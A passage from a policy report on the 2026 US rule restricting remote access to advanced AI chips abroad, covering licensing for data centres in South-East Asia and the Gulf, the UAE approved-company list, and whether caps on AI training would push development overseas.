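Because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, suppliers could have protected themselves by not asking who would use the chips. BIS dealt with this in a note to the section. The data centre has to check its customers, and the supplier has to obtain information about those checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

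This goes further than the customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024, which left out foreign neoclouds that bought their own chips. The new rule ties the duty to the chips, and a foreign neocloud that won't identify its customers will have trouble buying any. In a chain like Datasection's, naming the direct customer would no longer be enough.

Hosts must find out whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as the National Law Review quotes it. The licence requirement uses a narrower test, which is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Lawyers already differ on which companies it covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)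 treats any company under Chinese ownership or control as covered. Holland & Knight says only that the note appears to adopt a broad reading of "ultimate parent". The difference matters for a start-up with a Singapore headquarters and a Chinese founder who controls it.

BIS can also require a licence regardless of what a company already knows. It may send the company a letter saying that certain items need a licence because of the risk that they will end up in a restricted data centre, according to The National Law Review. Once the company has received the letter, it can't claim ignorance of that risk.

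The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that hosts' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need. A host without that right would have to persuade its tenant to disclose the tenant's owners and customers, or risk losing its chip supply.

### Chips that are already installed

Chinese companies were probably already using more than a million H100-equivalents abroad when the rule appeared, so restricting only new shipments would have left a lot of capacity uncontrolled. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. If a Malaysian host buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the host needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part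 in importing it, and that American operators abroad get no exception.

When suppliers ship chips without a licence, they must tell the recipient that later use for covered companies above the threshold needs BIS's authorisation. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in paragraph (e) of the new section. A host that received the notice would find it hard to claim that it didn't know the rule.

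A data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of compute to covered companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, because the wording requires hosts to have the licence by that date. Hosts that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which would presumably cut them off from new American chips. This is a serious threat to a neocloud that plans to grow or needs replacement parts, but less so to a host that has all the machines it wants.

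WilmerHale says that in this provision BIS neither specifies which existing prohibition the licence would lift nor defines "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

BIS will review applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them as under the Diffusion Rule, so the new rule isn't a ban. It can therefore approve a shopping service and refuse a language-model developer, but applicants can't predict the result. In one discouraging precedent, BIS had returned without action ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications to put H200s in their own South-East Asian data centres. But those companies wanted to own the chips, whereas a rental leaves someone else in control of them.

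### Five countries and the foreign chip factories

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to any quantity and any use, so a supplier needs a licence even to sell a Malaysian bank a few B200s for its own use. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS will decide case by case, considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

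Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts that local firms in Singapore will face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. That is true of buying the chips, but the exemption does not cover renting them out. Oracle could equip its site on the Indonesian island of Batam without a destination licence, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent those machines to a Chinese company above the threshold.

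Japan and Australia are not among the five countries. A host there can buy chips for local customers without a new licence, but section 744.24 applies if it rents them to covered companies. This is a large change from the Diffusion Rule, which set no quota for either country. The new rule treats renting in Osaka and Johor alike. Outside the five countries, hosts can still expand to serve everyone else. Within the five, the rule repeats the main fault of the quotas, because customers with no connection to China also have to go through licensing.

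The rule also limits Chinese firms' ability to design their own advanced chips and have them made in foreign factories. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, and BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The result depends partly on where the designer or its parent is based. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers outside China as well, notably in Israel. If the provision works, Chinese developers will have fewer substitutes for the chips they can no longer rent.

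### What the rule leaves out

The rule's most obvious omission is chips in American data centres. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. These chips have not left the United States, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover renting them to a Chinese company.

Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times doubted that large American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese firms, particularly direct competitors. They may be right about the largest companies, which have the most to lose in Washington, but this is less certain for smaller neoclouds with idle machines. American officials can also investigate and subpoena a provider at home far more easily than one in Johor. That makes the omission less dangerous than it looks, though it is odd in a rule meant to keep American computing power from Chinese firms.

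The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, defined as tools that a company has "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on TikTok. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. BIS says recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security. A supplier that relies on the exemption has to report the arrangement.

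This exemption could be large. ByteDance is thought to be the biggest Chinese tenant in Johor, and its main business abroad depends on recommendations. No public figures show how many of its rented chips it uses for this. A cloud provider may recognise large-scale training, as Heim and colleagues argued, but it would find it harder to tell a recommender model from a language model without seeing the customer's code. BIS therefore relies heavily on honest reporting. The exemption applies only to section 744.24, so chips for a recommender system in Malaysia still need a destination licence unless the recipient is American.

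The new end-use control does not apply to rentals below the threshold. That amount is too small for frontier training, but 700 H100s are useful for running experiments, adapting an existing model or serving a moderate number of users. A single allowance equals about 0.3 per cent of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese inference.

The rule also leaves out chips that are not subject to American export law. This category is small in practice, because the foreign direct product rule still covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS has kept that rule's worldwide scope. Companies also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American components. Even Huawei's chips are a legal risk for a foreign host, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using them "risks violating" the export regulations,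 according to Mondaq. The Straits Times suggests that the burden of complying could push South-East Asian operators towards Chinese technology. For now, China's domestic chip shortage limits how many Huawei could supply.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. BIS depends on suppliers to collect the records and on hosts to tell the truth about their customers, and the relevant facts are in foreign companies' accounts. It also needs help from governments with their own interests. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help it investigate suspected chip offences, especially the case involving Super Micro. As part of its response, BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports, tighten licensing or blacklist the companies involved. These threats give host governments a reason to cooperate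 but don't increase the number of BIS inspectors.

Errors in the rule's text may add to these difficulties. Analysts told The Straits Times that there were several, which they took as a clear sign that officials had rushed the rule. BIS can correct the errors after the comment period, but hosts have to meet the February deadline under the current text.

### Can BIS license a rented service?

Since 2009 BIS had treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to assert wider authority, because it regulates remote access provided by non-American companies. The firm doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) instead describes the rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it.

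BIS's authority looks strongest when a supplier ships new chips, because the supplier is exporting a physical object and BIS has long required licences based on what the buyer will do with an item. A licence that depends on future tenants is demanding, but it still sets a condition on an export. Even the 2009 letter upheld a condition that barred nationals of certain countries from "computational" access to exported machines.

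BIS's case is weaker when a host rents chips it already has to a new tenant. BIS then has to argue that the change of tenant is a transfer, although the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. Its regulations count some changes of use as transfers, but in 2023 it made an exception for repairs during which the owner keeps control of the machine.

The 90-day deadline for existing services is the hardest part of the rule to defend. If a host rented chips to a Chinese company before the rule and continues to do so, it has neither shipped anything nor changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale's complaint that BIS doesn't name the prohibition behind the deadline points to this problem. A court could uphold the rest of the rule and still find that, with the deadline, BIS was licensing a service. BIS might reply that it is only warning such hosts that it may refuse them chips later, which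 would be easier to justify but would constrain them less.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute over BIS's authority. BIS supported the bill, and opponents of the rule can cite that as a sign that the agency doubted it had the power already. But an agency may also ask for a clear power simply to avoid lawsuits. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had some support in both parties but had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

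Leah Fahy of the research firm Capital Economics told clients that Congress's annual defence bill, due in December, looked set to include further limits on China's remote access to American technology, The Straits Times reports. A clear provision of that kind would strengthen BIS's position from then on, but it would not show that BIS had the power in November.

### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

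In the introduction to the new rule, BIS also now says that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule was never limited to the company that receives the chips. In its view, a shipment was also "for" a covered company that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 requirement to report themselves.

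The claim could affect some of the largest deals. A cluster that one Chinese company rents in full would meet the test, and hosts have fitted out several data centres for single tenants. Suppliers that knew about the tenant before they shipped would be most at risk, and in Indonesia the seller itself had reportedly found the tenant. A supplier that didn't know would have a better defence, because the 2023 requirement also depended on knowledge.

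Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past projects "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed for three years without anyone noticing. The Straits Times says outright that the rentals were legal until November 2026. These comments don't settle the legal question, but they show that people in the market had not understood the phrase the way BIS now describes it.

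BIS's conduct is better evidence against the claim. In 2023 it asked the public what rules such renting might need, and in May 2025 it described training for Chinese companies only as a warning sign that suppliers should look into. If the supplier already needed a licence whenever a Chinese company used most of the data centre, BIS had good reason to say so then.

In BIS's favour, it never published a statement that exclusive tenants were exempt. The new interpretation is also narrower than a general claim that renting was illegal, since it leaves out tenants with half of a data centre or less. But neither the phrase nor BIS's 2023 example of a Chinese cloud company operating abroad suggests the specific limit of 50 per cent. A company facing a penalty would probably argue that it had no fair notice of that limit, and the argument looks strong.

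Nvidia's unwritten limit resembles this test, since a 49 per cent cap would keep Chinese customers just below BIS's line. Nvidia may have learned how officials were interpreting the 2023 rule, or Nvidia and BIS may both have picked a simple majority as the natural limit.

### The dispute over who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule itself went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

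Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented and thought it might be a sign that coordination on export controls had broken down. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* cites the South China Morning Post for his remarks.

The dispute had become public two days before the press release, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had delayed putting Megaspeed on its trade blacklist for months, against the wishes of his own department and several others. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

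Axios, citing six senior sources, reported that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion on three occasions, in May, in August and on 5 November, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted (relayed in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*). At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. Lutnick's spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. Trump confirmed that Lutnick and Bessent disagreed about China and said both views were acceptable.

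These reports concern smuggling and Megaspeed more than renting, so they don't show that Lutnick opposed every part of the remote access rule. But BIS is part of his department and has to decide licence applications, advise companies and investigate violations. Case-by-case review gives it wide discretion. If its leaders disagree with the rule, they could weaken it by granting licences freely, while officials elsewhere in government may press for refusals, so applicants have reason to wonder whose policy will apply to them. Lutnick was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

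### The first effects

Banks reacted within days. Aolani Cloud, the Singapore company that was to supply ByteDance in Malaysia, had recently begun inviting lenders to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips. Bankers at five institutions discussed pulling out or staying out because they feared breaking the new rule, and work on the loan stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. Some bankers privately called the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to go ahead in full compliance.

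At the price implied by ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, the loan would buy about 6,900 B200s, roughly a fifth of the planned total and 21 times the new threshold. The project would therefore need a licence under section 744.24 unless ByteDance used the chips only for recommendations. Because Aolani is not American, its supplier would need a destination licence in either case.

The loan also shows how a rule can have an effect before BIS has decided any applications. A large Chinese customer used to make a loan safer because its payments secured the debt. Now that customer may be unable to use the machines lawfully, and the bank can't tell how BIS will decide. Katten lists companies that finance foreign data centres among those the rule may affect. Smaller neoclouds that depend on borrowing will probably be affected sooner than large companies that can buy chips with their own money.

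Singapore's government, which wants both American chips and Chinese business, neither endorsed nor criticised the rule. Within hours of the announcement, two ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore firms. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws, including export controls.

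Malaysia has more to lose, because much of the capacity that Chinese firms rent is in Johor. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records would help an inspector find missing chips but would be less useful for identifying tenants, since a rented chip draws the same power whoever uses it.

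Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expected AI investment to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors waited to see how licensing would work. She thought demand from local businesses and governments would keep data-centre construction going more broadly.

China condemned the restrictions and said it would "take the necessary steps" to protect its interests. Fahy expected Beijing to appeal first to Trump, who was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and then perhaps to retaliate by tightening its export controls on critical minerals. A senior White House official had reportedly said that American export controls would not be negotiable at the summit.

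## Are the Gulf's data centres a way round American limits?

The remote access rule has a separate clause for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where one of the largest AI data-centre projects outside the United States is under construction. Unlike the sites in Johor, this project has Washington's explicit support. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Washington has therefore made a conditional exception to its own limits for the Gulf. The conditions might not stop Chinese firms from renting from Gulf operators, American developers from training there to avoid rules at home, or Gulf governments from becoming frontier developers themselves.

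### What is built and what is on paper

People often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. The campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

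Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and the partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this part as almost finished. Later that month The National wrote that it should still open that year, but that it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

The table converts these power figures into a rough number of chips. It assumes that each B200 draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, and counts as 2.3 H100s.

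| Part of the campus | Status in October 2026 | B200s it could power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | Almost finished, by one account | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| Other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE | Part of the phase under construction | 400,000 | 920,000 |
| Remaining 4 gigawatts | On paper | 2 million | 4.6 million |

On this estimate, the whole of Stargate UAE would have slightly more computing power than Chinese firms were renting worldwide in late 2026. The part nearest completion would have less than a quarter as much. The estimate could easily be a third too high or too low, since the partners may choose other chips. The budget is another reason for caution. At the price implied by ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, half a million B200s would cost about $35 billion, but Reuters puts the cost of the whole of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Either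 the partners are paying less for chips, they plan to buy fewer, or the budget leaves some out.

Some chips have already arrived. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* links to a Gulf News report in which Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced a first batch of next-generation American chips. These chips can't be used until a data centre has power and cooling for them.

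The data centres that were already running in the UAE are small by comparison. Together they used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, The National reports. That is an average of roughly 340 megawatts across all kinds of computing. Amazon, one of the operators, had sites in the UAE and Bahrain.

Saudi Arabia also wants to host AI on a large scale, mainly through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Between them, the two countries have brought OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google into their projects, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). UA.News puts the planned capacity in the Middle East in the thousands of megawatts, but planned capacity doesn't show how many chips are running.

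### Why the Gulf builds and why American companies come

For American companies, the Gulf's main attraction is electricity. About 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a connection to the US grid, and a new AI campus can wait years to connect. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National considers this coordination harder for competitors to copy than the country's abundant energy.

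Even so, the UAE doesn't have enough spare power for the campus. At its full load of 5 gigawatts, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what the country consumed in 2025. Two state-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion solar plant, due in 2027, with enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours without sun. A new gas-fired plant will add another gigawatt for data centres. Even if the campus took the entire output of both plants, it would still need 3 gigawatts from elsewhere.

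The Gulf states also have money to invest and want income from something other than oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The governments and their companies are large customers too. UA.News reports that on 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42, under which it will use OpenAI's software to plan production and trading.

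BIS eased US controls on the UAE in July 2026. Its stated reasons included military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's role as a trading hub. BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls.

### From missile list to approved list

American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE since the 2023 rule took effect. BIS had applied the requirement to several existing groups of countries, and the UAE was in one of them, Country Group D:4, which BIS uses to control missile technology. BIS kept enforcing this requirement when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and its quotas in May 2025.

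The two governments announced their AI agreement in the same month. The UAE promised matching investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. This condition helps pay for data centres in the United States, so that Emirati construction adds to American capacity instead of replacing it, but it does not control who uses the machines in Abu Dhabi.

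In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, the group with the best access to licence exceptions. The law firm Arnold & Porter welcomed the change in *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), arguing that the old classification had treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

For AI chips, however, the change was smaller than the new group implies. Countries in A:5 are normally free of the chip requirement, but BIS kept it for the UAE by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports that such hardware had become licence-free for the country. An exporter can do without a licence only if the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

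- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply to BIS, which will consider their compliance record. BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule. If registering a company in Delaware were enough, Sheikh Tahnoun could continue to control G42.

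The July rule sets no maximum number of chips for any company on the list. Under ordinary licensing, officials approve a stated quantity and can refuse the next order. They have given up that regular check for G42, Microsoft and the other listed companies, though they can still remove a company from the list.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an investment company backed by the UAE government. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). That link is a reason to ask whether officials judged MGX impartially, but it is not evidence that MGX would misuse the chips.

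The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's position. The country has been subject to the same chip licensing requirement as the UAE since 2023, so suppliers still need licences to send advanced chips to Humain.

### What the November clause adds

Holland & Knight describe the UAE clause in the remote access rule as a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. It sounds almost identical to the July requirement, and the reason for adding it is probably technical. In July BIS based the requirement for the most powerful chips on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it was enforcing only in certain places. In November it abolished the worldwide requirement. By then the UAE was no longer in D:4, so if the rule had not included a UAE clause, exporters could have sent the most powerful chips to almost any Emirati buyer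 without a Chinese parent.

On this reading, the clause keeps the July arrangement in force, and the preapproved entities are those on the July list. The clause is separate from the requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a diversion risk.

The UAE clause is stricter in one respect, because an American company must be on the list to qualify for the exemption, whereas any American recipient can qualify in those five countries. The neocloud CoreWeave, for example, is not on the July list, so its suppliers would need a licence to equip a site of its own in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor.

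### Could Chinese firms rent from Gulf operators?

The simplest worry is that G42, or another operator in the UAE, would rent its chips to a Chinese developer. G42 can receive chips without a licence and has a strong commercial incentive to rent some of them out.

The remote access rule now restricts this. BIS stated in July that a place on the approved list does not override its controls on how buyers use the chips, and the new data-centre control, section 744.24, is in the same part of the regulations as those controls. The new control makes no exception for American operators, as WilmerHale note, so G42 and Microsoft face the same threshold as a neocloud in Osaka. The threshold is about 334 B200s, roughly 0.3 per cent of the number that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power.

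A Chinese company would also have difficulty installing its own machines in the UAE, because the older licence requirement for covered companies applies there too. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Mondaq.

The wording of the approved list may restrict renting further. The exemption requires every "end user" to be on the list, but it is unclear from the July rule whether that includes a customer who rents the chips. In November BIS called a tenant that takes most of a data centre a "remote end user". If "end user" covers such tenants here too, even a French bank that rented most of a Core42 site would have to be on the list, or the supplier would need a licence. BIS may not have intended to restrict ordinary cloud business so heavily, but a cautious supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

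The evidence so far points to South-East Asia rather than the Gulf. None of the known leases with a confirmed location is in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Smaller rentals could have gone unreported, however, and the UAE's pledge to cut its AI ties with China implies that such ties existed.

G42 also has a strong financial reason to comply. At Datasection's Osaka price, a tenant renting a cluster as large as the one ByteDance plans in Malaysia would pay about $1 billion a year. To earn that, G42 would risk the chip supply of a $30 billion project. Critics such as Warren have a point, though, because that risk is less of a deterrent if the host expects Washington to forgive a close military partner that also invests heavily in the United States.

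Smuggling is a different risk, because the chips would leave the data centre. BIS says it has export control officers in the UAE and works with the authorities there to stop illicit networks from exploiting the country's good transport links. American partners on site would help, since Oracle would presumably notice racks missing from a cluster it helps to run. They would be less useful for checking tenants in any parts of the campus that G42 runs alone.

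### Could American developers train there to avoid rules at home?

At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, 100,000 B200s would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 4. The whole of Stargate UAE could perform five times as much. OpenAI and the other seven American companies on the list can ship chips there without a licence for each order. The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so these companies would not need a licence under that control to send a closed model to Abu Dhabi.

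A cap on training by American companies would cover a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but a cap on training inside the United States would not. The federal government would have more influence over the Emirati cluster than over most foreign sites because it could take the company off the approved list and stop further chip deliveries, though chips already delivered would keep working.

There is little sign that American companies chose the UAE to avoid regulation, and the wait for electricity at home is enough to explain their choice. They mostly describe using the data centres to serve customers. According to Reuters, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The ADNOC agreement is also about using models. These plans don't prevent OpenAI from training models there, since a cluster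 built to run models can often train them too.

Supporters base their case on the matching investment. BIS says approved Emirati buyers will get their chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". But a developer with clusters in both countries can still choose where to run its largest job. In January 2025 the Biden White House argued against offshoring the technology at all, and the July rule gives that concern much less weight.

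### Could Gulf governments become frontier developers?

A government has more freedom with chips it owns than with chips it rents. If G42 kept a tenth of Stargate UAE for its own models, it would have about 50,000 B200s, which could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is 70 per cent of the estimated computing used to train Grok 4. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can also receive chips without a licence. The UAE could therefore have the computing power for a very large model within a few years, if G42 completes the cluster and gets to use part of it.

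Computing power is only one requirement, and the known Emirati work is on a much smaller scale. UA.News reports that ENERGYai, ADNOC's system for the oil industry, uses a language model with 70 billion parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training such a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4. ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI suggests that, for now, the company would rather buy access to a leading model than wait for a local one. But this is one company's choice, and the government may well want a national model for security reasons.

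The American safeguards here are weaker than those against Chinese tenants. The data-centre threshold doesn't apply, because the UAE is not an arms-embargoed country. G42 is restrained by its dependence on American suppliers for new chips, and the April 2027 deadline gives BIS a chance to set conditions. Supporters of the arrangement do not necessarily see an Emirati frontier model as a failure. Arnold & Porter call the UAE a "trusted node" in the American supply chain, and the developer of a model trained on Nvidia chips would still depend on American technology. That dependence would do little to reassure someone who wants to limit the number of frontier developers in the world.

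### War and the reliability of the capacity

All of these uses depend on the data centres staying open. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, Reuters reports. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and claimed to show its location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

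The UAE has responded by rethinking the campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security.

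If the machines are spread across several small sites, a single missile could destroy only part of the capacity, and a company that serves users could send requests to the surviving sites. But several small sites are still a poor substitute for one cluster in a large training run. Each site also needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, which raises the cost.

Spreading machines across several sites would not help an operator serve more Chinese customers, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

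An American developer could keep copies of its data and weights at home and restart an interrupted training run there, provided it had enough free chips. The UAE would have no such fallback at home if its own sites were attacked. The risk of attack is therefore a larger obstacle to an independent Emirati frontier programme than to OpenAI's use of the same cluster.

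## Would developers move abroad to escape a cap on training itself?

The limits described so far keep computing power away from foreign companies and governments. A state could also limit its own developers, for example by forbidding training runs above a certain number of operations. Opponents of such caps predict that developers would train their models abroad instead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this kind of argument, reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. OpenAI would itself have to obey the rules, so its prediction needs independent support.

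No state seems to have tried a cap on training, so nobody can test the prediction directly. The nearest evidence, from climate policy and Singapore's pause on new data centres, suggests that much training would move abroad if a cap covered only training inside the country, since developers can already rent clusters elsewhere. A cap that also covered a developer's foreign operations and its supply of chips would be much harder to escape.

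### Caps, reporting rules and voluntary pauses

As of late November 2026, no country appears to have a law that forbids training above a fixed size. The closest American proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules for it. The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system.

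This threshold is low for the largest developers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10,000 B200s in 13. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Democrats will have majorities in the next Congress, but divided government will make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

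Other measures sound similar but would not cap training:

- The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another American bill, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Developers could still train models of any size that their existing machines allow.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
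- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, applies to developers that have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) explains that they must write and keep a safety protocol before they release such a model. The law can forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it sets no maximum size.
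- American export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, by the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Those controls concerned who could use finished models.

Several companies also paused some of their own training in 2026. A voluntary pause gives a developer no reason to move abroad, because it can resume at home if it wants to. In September, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, but their offer placed no legal limit on training.

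The think tank ITIF opposes the Sanders–Casar bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation, competitiveness* (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argues that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs and other benefits. This objection has little to do with relocation, but it would be weaker if leakage were high, because much of the research Castro wants would then move abroad rather than stop.

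### How to calculate leakage

The leakage rate, L, is a ratio:

L = extra activity abroad caused by the limit ÷ reduction at home caused by the limit

Economists use the same ratio for carbon dioxide. In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses*, Branger and Quirion (2014) compare emissions inside and outside a group of countries with those in a scenario where the group had no climate policy.

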